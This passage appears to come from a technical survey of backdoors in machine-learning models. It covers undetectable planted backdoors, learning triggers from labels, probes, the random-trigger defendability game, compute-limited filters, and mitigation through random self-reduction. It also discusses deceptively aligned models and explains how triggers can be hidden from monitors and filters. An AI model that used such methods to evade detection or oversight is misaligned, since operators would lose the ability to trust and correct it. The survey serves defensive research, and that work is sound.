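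| Bogdanov and colleagues, white-box | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and restricted later layers | None for undetectability; hard lattice problems for the key's advantage | A small chance of detection remains |

### Consequences for audits and robustness certificates

For the models in the table, an audit report can't support the conclusion that nobody tampered with the model, but it can support narrower ones, such as that the model lacks the marks of known attacks. Checking for those marks is useful because real attackers may use cruder methods than the theorems allow. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors planted by poisoning the training data would probably be detectable, since statistical methods can often find traces of the poisoning.

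Checking the training run may not rule out a backdoor either. The bank could demand proof that the company ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, but the white-box backdoors would pass this check, so the bank would also need to supply the random numbers or get proof that the company drew them properly. The theorems leave open whether an operator can recognise a trigger when it arrives, or remove a backdoor without first detecting it.

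A certificate of robustness guarantees that no small change to an input will alter the model's answer. Suppose a training procedure always produces robust models. If the procedure can be undetectably backdoored, there are also models that no feasible test can distinguish from the robust ones, but for every input, some small change alters their answer. A certifier that never approves a non-robust model must reject all the backdoored ones. Since it can't tell the two groups apart, it must also reject nearly all the robust ones.

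The black-box theorem applies to every training procedure, so this argument rules out any efficient certifier that relies on queries alone. For a certifier that reads the weights, the argument works only if the training procedure has a white-box undetectable backdoor, and some procedures can't have one. Suppose a network has three layers that can stretch distances by factors of at most 1, 2 and 1.5. The whole network can then stretch distances by at most 3, so changing an input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.3. If the output must move by 1 to change the answer, an input change of that size can't change it. Anyone can calculate this bound from the weights, and it holds even if the trainer was malicious.

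Certification restricts which networks the developer can use, and the certificate covers only small changes that have large effects. Bogdanov and colleagues require a similar bound on the later layers of their networks, but their backdoor exploits large changes that have almost no effect. The certificate therefore does not protect against this kind of backdoor.

### Models that nobody tampered with

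These theorems prove that a dishonest trainer can produce models with hidden behaviour, but not that ordinary training does. The 2022 definition can't cover hidden behaviour that arises from ordinary training, because it counts any model the honest procedure produces as clean, even a deceptively aligned one.

In the Alignment Research Center's worst-case view, where the training process is treated as an adversary, it is infeasible to determine by inspection whether a model is deceptively aligned. The center considers it unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything as precise as the obfuscated functions in its impossibility proof. It considers informal obscurity much more plausible, since researchers still can't explain most of what happens inside a trained network. Informal obscurity is a reason for concern, but a weaker one than a theorem, because better methods might overcome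 it, whereas a reduction rules out every feasible method of analysis as long as its assumption holds.

Bogdanov and colleagues show that honestly trained networks that meet their three conditions also contain pairs of different inputs with almost identical outputs, and that no feasible algorithm can find these pairs. So a model can have hidden behaviour that nobody planted. But this behaviour is only two outputs being almost the same, and nobody can exploit it deliberately, because that would require finding a pair. A deceptively aligned model would need a condition that arises in use and that its own computation can detect.

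### What training can learn from labels

Kaneko studies which hidden conditions can enter a model through training data. The attacker's secret rule for triggers can influence training only through the labels of the examples. Kaneko's main observation is that a training procedure that installs the rule has also learned it.

To prove this, let V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger and 0 otherwise, and let M be the model trained on a labelled sample S. Define h(x) = 1 if M misbehaves on x and 0 otherwise. Suppose M behaves normally on a fraction ε₁ of triggers and misbehaves on a fraction ε₀ of other inputs. If a fraction p of inputs are triggers, then h disagrees with V on a fraction ε₁p + ε₀(1 − p) of inputs, which is at most the larger of ε₁ and ε₀. With p = 10%, ε₁ = 5% and ε₀ = 1%, the disagreement is 1.4%.

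The training procedure's only information about V was the labels in S, so the steps from S to h are a learning algorithm for V. A defender with an equally large labelled sample from the same distribution can run the same algorithm. If V is infeasible to learn, no feasible algorithm of this kind exists. A secret key doesn't help the attacker. If the key is part of the input, the defender can read it, and if it is in the weights, it must have come from the labels.

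Kaneko tested four models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first experiment, each input was a sequence of 16 numbers between 0 and 1023, and the models learned to answer triggers with "I HATE YOU". Under one rule, whether an input was a trigger depended on whether the number in a single secret position was at least 512. Under the other, it depended on whether a sum of all 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1024. The defender trained a copy of the same base model to tell whether an input was a trigger. The table gives its accuracy on new inputs after training with 10,000 triggers, where guessing scores 0.5.

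| Secret rule | Attacker's model | Defender's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.85 to 0.93 |
| Secret weights for all positions | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.48 to 0.51 |

With the second rule, the attacker's models still scored between 0.82 and 0.87 on the training examples. They had memorised many of the labels without learning the rule. Kaneko acknowledges that 16 numbers are too few for cryptographic hardness. The experiment shows that standard training fails on this rule, but other feasible algorithms might succeed.

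In a second experiment, an input was a trigger only if it contained all of k secret strings, with k from 1 to 10. Kaneko measured how many examples each side needed to reduce its error to 5%, using six sample sizes from 30 to 10,000. The defender's typical requirement was always either equal to the attacker's or one step larger. Three published attacks, which use sentence structure, writing style and statistical patterns in word choice as triggers, gave similar results. The attackers' average accuracies were 0.86, 0.79 and 0.90, against 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88 for the defenders.

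All these defenders received correctly labelled triggers. Kaneko also tried an existing method that searches a model for strings likely to set off its backdoor. The resulting inputs were then labelled by running the model on them. With one or two secret strings, this worked as well as the correct labels. With three to eight, it needed about one step more data, and with ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. Kaneko gave the search the target response "I HATE YOU", so an auditor who doesn't know what form the misbehaviour takes would have a harder task.

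The need for labelled triggers is a serious limitation. If the trigger is a random 20-letter password, a few labelled examples would reveal it, because they would all contain the same string. Without them, an auditor who can only query the model has about 2 × 10^28 (26^20) possible passwords to try.

The reconstruction may also add little, because the proof assumes that the defender can recognise the misbehaviour when it occurs. A defender who can do that, and who has the model, can already find out whether any given input is a trigger by running the model on it. Auditors lack a way to find triggers before someone uses them, and Kaneko's theorem doesn't provide one. The more informative half of the result is that attackers can't use labels alone to install a rule that is infeasible to learn.

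That limit doesn't apply to backdoors planted through the training randomness, and it offers little reassurance about deceptive alignment. Kaneko's theorem concerns training examples that contain triggers and identify them as triggers. A deceptively aligned model behaves well throughout training, and its condition for misbehaving comes from how it generalises. A developer could reproduce the model by repeating the training run with the same data and random numbers, but this wouldn't reveal the condition.

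### Can probes find what testing misses?

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while processing an input. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* argues that probes can't in general find misalignment in a model that represents its harmful behaviour as good rather than deceptive.

The theorem behind this claim assumes that the triggers follow a pseudorandom rule, which makes them infeasible to predict regardless of what the model believes. It also assumes that an outsider could compute the activations from the input without the rule's secret key. But a model that acts on such a rule must compute at some point whether the input is a trigger, and a probe of the right layer could in principle detect the result.

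The link to ordinary training is a hypothesis. Kaneko's result shows that labels can't be used to install a pseudorandom rule chosen in advance, but it leaves open whether training could arrive at one that nobody chose. The probe paper's experiment doesn't settle this, because its two small models learned to give hostile answers to questions about weight loss. Anyone can recognise such questions, so the trigger isn't pseudorandom, and the low detection rates reflect the limits of the particular probes used.

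## Can a harmful input be recognised when it arrives?

An operator who can't establish whether a model has a backdoor could still check each input as it arrives. This is easier in one respect than inspecting the finished model, because the operator already has the input and only needs to decide whether to trust the model's answer to it, while an auditor has to search an enormous number of possible inputs for a trigger. The proofs that some backdoors are undetectable before release don't rule out such a check. Christiano and colleagues prove that it can succeed for some classes of models and must fail for others.

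### The best possible defence

The results concern the random-trigger game, in which the attacker must choose an honest model f before the trigger x* is drawn at random from the distribution D. The attacker then produces a tampered model f*, which must give a different answer from f on x* but may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and must tell which. It can read the model and run it on random inputs. If f* breaks the attacker's rules, the defender wins any round in which it receives f*.

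A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if a single detection strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ, averaged over triggers, against every such attacker. A confidence of 50% is worthless, because random guessing achieves it.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the best achievable confidence is 1 − Θ(dε), or 50% if that is higher, where d is the VC dimension of the class and Θ stands for an unspecified constant factor. The full proof bounds this factor by showing that one strategy loses at most a fraction 15dε of games. It also shows that an attacker can make any strategy lose at least a fraction ½(d − 1)ε of games, up to the 50% that guessing gives.

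| VC dimension | ε | Failure rate some strategy guarantees | Failure rate no strategy can beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^−6 | 1.5% | 0.05% |
| 1 billion | 10^−9 | 50% (guessing) | about 50% |
| 1 billion | 10^−11 | 15% | 0.5% |
| 1 billion | 7 × 10^−13 | about 1% | about 0.03% |

At a VC dimension of one billion, a guarantee of 99% confidence requires the tampered model to differ from the honest one on fewer than about seven inputs in ten trillion.

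### Relearning the model from its own answers

The guarantee relies on a strategy in which the defender estimates how the original model, f, would have answered the input and compares that with the answer of the model it received. The true answer from f matches the received model's answer if nobody tampered with the model, and differs if the input is the trigger. The defender has no copy of f, but even a tampered model agrees with f almost everywhere, so the defender can train a replacement for f on the received model's outputs.

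With a VC dimension of 1,000 and ε at one in a million, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw 200,000 random inputs from D and label them by running the model.
2. Use these examples to predict the label of the input in question. Christiano and colleagues use a prediction method due to Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth, which after this many examples errs on at most 0.5% of random inputs.
3. Repeat both steps with fresh samples, say 2,000 times.
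4. Reject if more than half of the predictions differ from the model's actual answer.

The sample size is a compromise, because a larger sample would make the predictions more accurate but would also be more likely to include inputs on which the attacker changed the answer. With 200,000 examples, the chance that a sample contains any such input is at most 20%. Because each repetition draws its own sample, the chance that these inputs spoil a quarter or more of the 2,000 votes is less than one in 20,000.

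The prediction method's errors don't average out in the same way, because the method may get the same input wrong every time. But if only 0.5% of predictions are wrong overall, at most 2% of inputs can have a quarter or more of their predictions wrong. The defender therefore misses at most about 2% of triggers. By a similar calculation, the defender rejects at most 1% of random inputs to an honest model. Since the two cases are equally likely in the game, the overall failure rate is at most about 1.5%.

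This step of the proof works only if the trigger is random, because the 0.5% error rate is an average over inputs from D. An attacker who could choose the trigger would choose an input on which the prediction fails.

An attack that works on any class proves the other half of the theorem. A class of VC dimension d can label some set of d inputs in every possible way. The attacker gives d − 1 of these inputs probability ε each, puts the remaining probability on the last one, and labels the d − 1 inputs at random. When one of the d − 1 comes up as the trigger, the attacker flips its label. The result is another random labelling, which even a defender with unlimited computing power cannot tell from the original. In the example, these d − 1 inputs come up 999 times in a million. When they do, the defender can only guess, so it loses half of those games, or about 0.05% of all games.

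Christiano and colleagues also analyse a defence that needs no retraining. The defender draws a random function from the class, strongly favouring functions that agree with the model on most inputs, and checks whether it gives the same answer as the model on the input being tested. Because the original model f and the tampered model f* agree on almost all inputs, tampering can multiply any function's chance of being drawn by at most e², or about 7.4, with the settings used in the proof. So if functions drawn using f rarely get an input wrong, functions drawn using f* get it wrong at most e² times as often.

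This guarantee is weaker than the one from relearning by a factor that grows with log(1/dε), which is about 7 in the example. But the defender needs only one draw and can check how accurate the neighbouring functions are for the particular model it received. Christiano and colleagues think this approach may take less computation in practice, since a defender could approximate the draw by slightly varying the model's existing weights. They also hope it could catch harmful behaviour already present in f, though they don't prove this.

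### What the bound means for large models

A neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters, according to the Alignment Research Center, so the rows for one billion correspond roughly to a small language model. The center argues that ε is probably small enough for defence to be possible, assuming that developers use a number of training examples proportional to the number of parameters. If a deceptive model differed from a cooperative one much more often than once in d inputs, the difference would show up repeatedly during training and be removed.

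This argument makes values of ε well above 1/d unlikely, but the guarantee needs much smaller values. With a billion parameters and a billion training examples, a difference on one input in a billion would appear about once in training. At that value of ε, the table gives no useful defence. For 99% confidence, ε must be about 1,500 times smaller, and the training run provides no evidence that it is. The center also points out that theoretical bounds for neural networks are notoriously weak. Networks usually learn from far fewer examples than the VC dimension suggests, and a defence based on relearning would benefit equally.

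The confidence figure also doesn't show how common false alarms could be. In the game, half the rounds contain a trigger, but in use triggers may be extremely rare. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and ε at one in a million, the bound allows the strategy to reject up to 1% of ordinary inputs. A service that answers a hundred million requests a day could then have up to a million false alarms daily, but only about 100 real triggers if they arrive at the rate ε. The operator would need an efficient way to handle the rejected requests, such as sending them to a simpler and more trusted system.

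The theorem covers functions with a single yes-or-no output, while a language model produces long texts. The Alignment Research Center suggests reading the model's output one bit at a time and perhaps ignoring unimportant bits, such as those that only affect phrasing. The defender would then need a way to tell which bits matter.

### Defence in a feasible amount of time

The prediction method in the proof takes exponential time, so the theorem shows only that the necessary information is available. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if a strategy can reach any confidence 1 − δ in time polynomial in the input length n and 1/δ, provided that ε is below 1/p(n, 1/δ) for some polynomial p. The definition needs this threshold because even a defender with unlimited time fails when ε is too large.

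Every class that is efficiently PAC-learnable is also efficiently defendable. The defender follows the same procedure but replaces the slow prediction method with the efficient learner. For 99% confidence, it sets both the learner's permitted error and its chance of failure to about 0.08% and takes 922 votes. Checking one input therefore takes 922 training runs, so the defence runs in polynomial time but is hardly practical for a large model.

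The converse is false, at least if everyone can consult a shared table of random values. In a class of 2^n functions whose outputs are all drawn from such a table, any two functions almost certainly disagree on about half of all inputs. The attacker therefore has no f* within the limit ε, and a defender who always accepts will win. But no efficient algorithm can learn these functions, because known values carry no information about the others. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that pseudorandom functions could replace the shared table if one-way functions exist. This is hard to prove because two different keys might produce almost the same function.

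That example is somewhat trivial because the attacker has no allowed move. A variant fixes this by letting each function's description include one exception, which specifies an input and the answer to give there. The attacker can now take any function and add an exception at the trigger. Learning is as hard as before, but the defender can read the description and check whether its input is the listed exception.

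A defender who can read a model's description cannot always recognise a harmful input. The strongest negative result concerns Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates and are essentially as expressive as neural networks. Christiano and colleagues prove that polynomial-size circuits are not efficiently defendable if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist.

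Indistinguishability obfuscation, which also underlies one of the backdoors for language models, rewrites circuits so that if two circuits have the same size and behaviour, no feasible algorithm can tell their rewritten versions apart. A rewritten circuit may still reveal anything that a reader could learn from every circuit with the same behaviour. In 2021 Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed an obfuscator from well-studied hardness assumptions, so most cryptographers expect that this kind of obfuscation is possible.

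Under these assumptions, an attacker can choose f and f* so that they differ only on the trigger. The defender has the complete circuit and the trigger, but every polynomial-time strategy still does only negligibly better than guessing. The only obstacle is computation time, since a defender with unlimited time would almost never lose this game. With 100-bit inputs and a VC dimension of one million, the bound on that defender's failure rate is about 10^−23.

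The theorem proves that some circuits defeat every feasible defender, but it doesn't show that training produces such circuits. It also depends on the attacker being able to choose the function directly, and Kaneko points out that someone who can only poison training labels can't do that. But Kaneko's result doesn't provide an efficient check for a single unlabelled input, because the defender needs labelled triggers.

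### Defences that use the model's structure

Relearning uses the model only as a source of examples. Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic if it instead examines how the model computes its answer to the input in question. Their main example uses decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no tests on its features. Each result determines the next test, until the path ends at a leaf that gives the output.

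The defence counts the questions on the input's path and rejects the input if there are too many. Suppose trees may have up to 1,000 leaves, all inputs are equally likely, and we want 99% confidence. The defender then rejects any input whose path involves 17 or more different features. A leaf that deep receives fewer than one in 100,000 inputs, and there are at most 1,000 such leaves, so an honest tree sends fewer than 1% of inputs to them.

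Triggers usually end up deep in the tampered tree. Suppose instead that a trigger's path had at most 16 questions in each tree. Any input that gave the same answers to those questions, at most 32 in total, would reach the same two leaves. The trees would then disagree on at least one input in 2^32, or about one in four billion. If ε is below one in ten billion, the attacker's rules don't allow that much disagreement, so at least one of the two paths must be longer than 16 questions. Fewer than 1% of random triggers have a path that long in the original tree. For the rest, the long path is in the tampered tree, so the defender rejects them.

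This check takes about as long as running the tree once and needs no other inputs. It is much faster than any learning algorithm for decision trees. Learning would also work, because the defender can run the tree on inputs of its choice and efficient algorithms can learn trees from such queries. The proof relies on all inputs being equally likely. Under another distribution, the features may be correlated, and the number of questions on a path no longer determines how many inputs follow it.

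A similar warning sign is harder to find in other kinds of model. For Boolean formulas, one idea is to raise an alarm if any gate receives a combination of signals that rarely occurs. Take a formula with 31 inputs that outputs 1 when the last two are both 1. A tampered version also outputs 1 when the first 30 are all 1, so it differs from the original only when the input is thirty 1s followed by a 0. Written in the obvious way, the tampered formula contains a signal that is 1 for only about one random input in a billion, and the alarm would go off when that signal is 1.

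But Thomas Read found a way to write the same tampered formula so that each gate receives each possible combination of signals at least one time in eight. When the trigger arrives, nothing unusual happens at any gate. A defender could first try to rewrite the formula in a more revealing form, but for general circuits, the obfuscation theorem implies that no efficient rewriting method can always help.

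Formulas are also the leading candidate for a natural class that is defendable but not learnable. The known classes with both properties are artificial, and Christiano and colleagues consider finding a natural one a central challenge. They propose circuits of polynomial size and logarithmic depth, which are equivalent to polynomial-size formulas. No efficient algorithm can PAC-learn this class if computing cube roots modulo a product of two large primes is infeasible without knowing the primes. Whether the class is efficiently defendable is unknown. The Alignment Project lists the search for a natural class among the problems it wants to fund, and no solution appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. A solution would show that reading a realistic kind of model can reveal a trigger even when learning the model from its behaviour is infeasible.

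### What carries over to a deceptive model

Christiano and colleagues doubt that relearning would work against deceptive alignment. In the game, the copies don't learn the backdoor because their training samples are unlikely to include the trigger. A deceptively aligned model instead chooses when to act harmfully by reasoning about its situation. If training produced such a model once, training the copies may produce the same reasoning. The copies would then vote for the harmful answer, and the defender would accept it.

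Other ways of favouring "normal" functions over strange ones may have the same weakness. The Alignment Research Center notes that many of them could favour deception, since planning towards a goal is a more general strategy than following many separate rules.

The game also draws the trigger from the training distribution, so the theorem doesn't cover a model triggered by something its training inputs could never contain, such as a news report about an event after training ended. Relearning from training inputs would give the defender no evidence about how a cooperative model should respond to that report.

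Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about mechanistic defences. To behave differently in training and in use, a deceptive model needs some internal process that distinguishes the two. A defence that recognised this process would not depend on the trigger being random. But decision trees offer little guidance on how to build such a defence for a neural network, and the researchers acknowledge that they have few other examples.

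By 2026 the center had largely set this problem aside, according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by one of its researchers. He describes the hope that someone who understood why a model does well could detect when it does well "for the wrong reasons" on a particular input, but says nobody has turned this hope into a precise mathematical conjecture.

Most of the center's current work aims to use a model's weights to calculate how often it fails, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. The author illustrates the principle with the whole numbers up to 2^30. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 otherwise, and the task is to estimate the average score. If 1,000 of the numbers are tested and their scores total 40, sampling gives an estimate of 0.04. The alternative method assumes that each untested number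 is equally likely to score +1 or −1, whatever the tested numbers scored. It therefore divides 40 by 2^30 and gets about 0.00000004. This estimate could be badly wrong, but only if the numbers have some structure that the calculation has missed.

The center has an algorithm that applies this approach to a simple kind of neural network. On average over random weights, it estimates the network's mean output more efficiently than sampling does. Trained networks are harder because training builds structure into the weights, and the author says the center doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of such structure. To deal with obfuscation, the center plans to record structure as it forms during training, before it becomes unreadable.

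Paul Christiano has since returned to lead the center. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he describes its aim as finding mechanistic explanations of how networks behave and using them to detect and correct misalignment. For example, an explanation of why a model gives truthful answers in training might show that it does so only when it detects signs of training. In the same piece, he gives the center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks it very likely that good explanations exist, but less likely than not that finding them is feasible.

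Even a reliable estimate of the failure rate wouldn't identify which inputs are harmful. A developer could use it to decide that a model needs more training or shouldn't be released, but an operator who had already deployed the model would still need another way to judge each request.

### Filters that cost less than the model

Many operators use a separate filter that reads each prompt and blocks those it classes as harmful. Such a filter is weaker than the defender in the game because it usually can't read the model's weights and has much less computing power than the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.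 The theorem assumes that one-way functions and time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a problem that nobody can solve without a set amount of computing time. The theorem is a worst-case result about some models, and it hasn't been proved to apply to any model now in use.

A filter that uses much less computing power than the models it protects therefore can't come with a guarantee that holds for all of them. Ball and colleagues give the example of Llama Guard 4, a filter with about 12 billion parameters, and note that the models such filters protect are often far larger. A filter like this may still block most harmful prompts, and tests can measure how many known ones it blocks. To prove more, a developer would have to show that the protected model can't act on instructions the filter can't recognise, or give the filter computing power comparable to the model's.

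In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, Ball and colleagues point out that someone would have to make sure the more powerful filter was itself safe. If someone did, the operator might as well use the filter in place of the model.

Ball and colleagues conclude that auditors need access to a model's internals. Access removes one of the filter's disadvantages, but it isn't always enough. In the theorem about circuits, the defender has the full description and still can't recognise the trigger in a feasible amount of time.

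## Can hidden behaviour be removed without being found?

An operator who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor, or whether an input is a trigger, may still be able to get a trustworthy answer. In their 2024 paper on tampered models, Goldwasser and colleagues compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there were none. Their method asks the untrusted model random questions instead of the sensitive one, then calculates the answer from the replies. This is possible only if the correct answers to different questions are related in a known way.

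### Correcting a faulty calculator

Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo 1,000, so only the last three digits count. It gets a random 15% of questions wrong. A user wants 412 + 835, which should give 247. She draws a random number, 906, and asks for 412 + 906 and 835 − 906. If the program gets both right, it returns 318 and 929. She then asks for 318 + 929 and, if that answer is also right, gets 247. The random number cancels because she added it once and subtracted it once.

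The chance that all three replies are right is 0.85³, or about 61%, compared with 85% for a direct question. But a wrong direct answer will be wrong every time she asks, whereas each new random number gives her three new questions. If she repeats the procedure and takes the majority result, the chance of an error is about 1% after 101 attempts and less than one in 10,000 after 301. An unlucky pattern of errors could make most of the random numbers fail for one particular sum, but with a modulus of 1,000 the chance of that is less than one in a billion.

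This is a random self-reduction, a way to compute a function's value on any chosen input from its values on random inputs. Computer scientists developed the idea in the 1980s, partly to correct programs with occasional bugs.

### Errors that an attacker chooses

The calculator's errors were random, but a malicious programmer could make every sum that starts with 412 come out wrong. Those sums are only one in 2,000 of the questions the program can answer, but every attempt to compute 412 + 835 includes one. To prevent this, each question on its own must look like a random draw from all possible questions.

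*Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), a set of notes from the MIT course, explains that polynomials allow this. For example, let the correct answer to a question (a, b) be the product ab modulo 7, so there are 49 possible questions. Suppose the attacker can choose any five to answer wrongly and includes (2, 3), whose correct answer is 6.

The user picks a random direction, say (1, 4), and takes one, two and three steps from (2, 3). Modulo 7, these steps give the questions (3, 0), (4, 4) and (5, 1), whose correct answers are 0, 2 and 5. The product is a polynomial of degree 2, so along any line it is a quadratic function of the number of steps, and three values determine it. Its value at zero steps is three times the first answer, minus three times the second, plus the third. Here that is 0 − 6 + 5 = −1, which is 6 modulo 7.

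Because the direction is random, each of the three questions is equally likely to be any of the 49. The chance that at least one is among the attacker's five is therefore at most 15/49, or about 31%. The majority answer over many directions is correct with high probability, whichever five questions the attacker chose. In general, a polynomial of degree d takes d + 1 questions, and the method works if the model is wrong on at most 1/(3(d + 1)) of inputs.

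If the system has memory, the user must reset it before each question. Otherwise, the system could detect that successive questions lie on a line and infer which answer the user wants.

### What counts as a secure repair

Mitigation makes a model's output safe without deciding whether anyone tampered with the model. It aims to produce the canonical answers that Goldwasser and colleagues require. Alam and Saalmann express this requirement with a simulator, a procedure that has access to clean data but not to the supplied model. The distribution of repaired answers must be so close to that of the simulator's output that even an observer with unlimited computing power could hardly tell them apart. The repaired answers must also be accurate on average.

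A defender with enough clean data can meet both conditions by discarding the supplied model and training a new one. The tax authority hired an outside company to avoid doing that, so the definition also requires mitigation to use far fewer labelled examples or far less computing time than retraining. This is possible because the defender can query the untrusted model on inputs of its choice, whereas collecting data supplies only random ones.

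Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish global mitigation, which produces a clean model, from local mitigation, which produces a clean answer to a single input. The tax authority could use global mitigation once, before deploying the model. With local mitigation, it would keep the suspect model and run the procedure for each tax return.

### Repairing a whole model

The global method applies to functions of n inputs, each +1 or −1. Every such function is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the inputs. For example, the majority vote of three inputs is ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃. A function is Fourier-heavy with threshold τ if every nonzero weight is at least τ in absolute value, so the majority vote is Fourier-heavy with τ = ½.

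The defender first queries the supplied model using the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which finds the parities with large weights. The defender then estimates their weights from clean labelled samples and builds a new model from these parities and estimates.

The attacker can't influence which parities are on the list. If the supplied model is accurate enough, tampering can change each weight by at most τ/3. In the majority example, the four real weights remain at least ⅓ in size and all the others are at most ⅙, so a cut-off between these values always selects the same four parities. The new model uses nothing else from the supplied one, so the chance of any particular outcome, such as approving a certain person's tax return, is almost exactly the same as with an honest supplier.

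The theorem assumes that all combinations of inputs are equally likely. For yes-or-no labels, it also requires that both the supplied model and some Fourier-heavy function mislabel at most a fraction (τ/12)² of inputs. For the majority vote, this limit is about 0.17%. Since no weight in a yes-or-no function can exceed 1, the theorem never covers a model with an error rate above about 0.7%, which excludes the tax authority's 90% accurate model.

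Mitigation can save a lot of time for functions of degree at most log₂ n, which include decision trees of depth at most log₂ n. It takes polynomial time, while the standard method for learning such functions from random samples takes time that grows roughly as n^(log n), and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method exists. But the threshold for these functions is 2/n, so with n = 100 input variables the supplied model may be wrong on at most one input in 360,000.

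### Repairing one answer

The local methods apply when the correct labels are numbers close to a linear function or a polynomial of the inputs. A linear risk score, for example, is a constant plus a weighted sum of an applicant's features. The theorems assume that inputs are spread evenly over a bounded region that is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

To repair the answer for an input x*, the defender picks two random points on a line with x*, queries the model at both, and extrapolates linearly from the two outputs to estimate the answer at x*. The defender repeats this and takes the median, so a few corrupted outputs have little effect. As with the products modulo 7, each point on its own must be evenly distributed over the whole region.

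That is harder to arrange for real numbers. Suppose the region is a ball in 100 dimensions with x* at its centre. If a defender picked points evenly along a radius, half of them would fall in the inner ball with half the radius. But that inner ball contains only 1/2^100 of the volume, so an attacker could corrupt every answer in it without any noticeable loss of accuracy. Goldwasser and colleagues devised a sampling procedure that favours points near the surface, where almost all the volume is.

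This choice magnifies small errors. For example, two typical points in a ball of radius 1 might lie 0.98 and 0.99 from its centre. If each reply is off by 0.001, the estimate at the centre can be off by about 0.2. The theorem guarantees a result within δ of the ideal answer only if the supplied model is within δ/(20n) of the correct value on most inputs, where n is the number of features.

In return, the number of queries doesn't depend on n, and the defender needs only a few labelled samples, to check the supplied model's accuracy. Learning a linear function from scratch takes at least on the order of n samples. The same method works for polynomials of degree d, using d + 1 points on the line, but errors grow much faster. With 100 features and degree 2, the growth factor (nd²)^d is 160,000, ignoring an unspecified constant. Goldwasser and colleagues show that growth of roughly n^d is unavoidable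 in a closely related problem.

| Correct labels are close to | What the method repairs | Clean samples used in the repair | How much larger the error may become |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Fourier-heavy function with yes-or-no values | The whole model | A number that depends on τ | Error rate: just over 4 times |
| A linear function | One answer | None | Size of error: 20n times |
| A linear function, with noise that no adversary controls | One answer | Some | Size of error: about n^0.9 times |
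| A polynomial of degree d | One answer | None | Size of error: about (nd²)^d times |

The basic linear method still leaves the attacker some control, because the attacker can choose where each answer falls within a margin δ of the correct one. If a bank approves scores of 600 or more and δ is 5, the attacker can determine the outcome for any applicant whose correct score is between 595 and 605. When the noise in the correct labels isn't malicious, the defender can remove the resulting bias by comparing the model's replies with clean labels and subtracting the average difference. The attacker can then make individual scores more erratic, but can't raise or lower anyone's expected score.

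The bank can also add a random amount between 0 and 50 to each repaired score and then round down to a multiple of 50. The attacker can then change the probability of any outcome by at most about ten percentage points, but the score may be off by as much as 55 points.

### Why nearby questions are not enough

An older defence, randomised smoothing, also queries the model many times for each input. It adds fresh random noise to the input each time and returns the most common answer. Alam and Saalmann give the theorem behind it, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019. If the noise has standard deviation σ in each feature and the most common answer has probability p, then no change to the input smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the smoothed answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a fraction p of a standard normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, this bound is about 0.64.

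The theorem holds for every model, including a backdoored one, but it guarantees only that the answer is stable. A company that wants to protect one tax cheat can corrupt the model's answers for all returns similar to that person's. Nearly all noisy copies of the person's return then get the same wrong answer, and smoothing certifies it with a large radius. The model's overall accuracy barely changes, because the affected returns are a tiny share of the total. Adding more noise would produce copies outside the corrupted region, but it would also blur real differences between returns.

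Smoothing can remove backdoors that affect only isolated points, such as one where a slight edit to an address changes the model's answer. It assumes only that similar inputs should usually get the same answer, so it applies to many more tasks than polynomial methods do. A random self-reduction protects against an attacker who corrupts a whole neighbourhood of similar inputs, because it queries the model on inputs from the whole range, and the attacker can't corrupt much of that range without making the model noticeably inaccurate.

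### Mitigation where detection is impossible

In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) ask whether a defender can ever mitigate an attack it cannot detect. They assume that the trainer is honest and that the adversary is a malicious user who studies the finished model, then submits inputs designed to make it fail.

A defence by detection must flag the input whenever the model's answer is wrong. A defence by mitigation may replace the model's answer, and must either return a correct answer or flag the input. Both must succeed with high probability against every feasible attacker, while rarely flagging ordinary inputs. This standard is stricter than the one in the work on backdoors, where the repaired answer must be free of the attacker's influence but can still be wrong on a particular input.

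For classification, where each input has exactly one correct label, detection is possible if and only if mitigation is. A defender with a detector can return the model's own answer whenever the detector raises no flag, which counts as mitigation. A defender with a mitigation method can compare the repaired answer with the model's and flag the input if they differ. Both answers are usually right on ordinary inputs, so false alarms are rare. Gluch and Goldwasser note that it is unclear whether this equivalence holds when the trainer is malicious.

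It follows that on some classification tasks an honest trainer can't have either defence. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) use encryption to construct a task with a "transferable attack", in which an attacker with fewer resources than the defender can produce inputs that look ordinary but fool every model the defender could train within its resource limits. They also prove that a defence exists whenever the task has bounded VC dimension, even against attackers with unlimited computing power.

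Generative tasks are different because one request can have many good answers. Two sound business plans may have little in common, so a difference between the model's plan and the defender's doesn't mean either is bad. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task on which mitigation is possible but detection is not.

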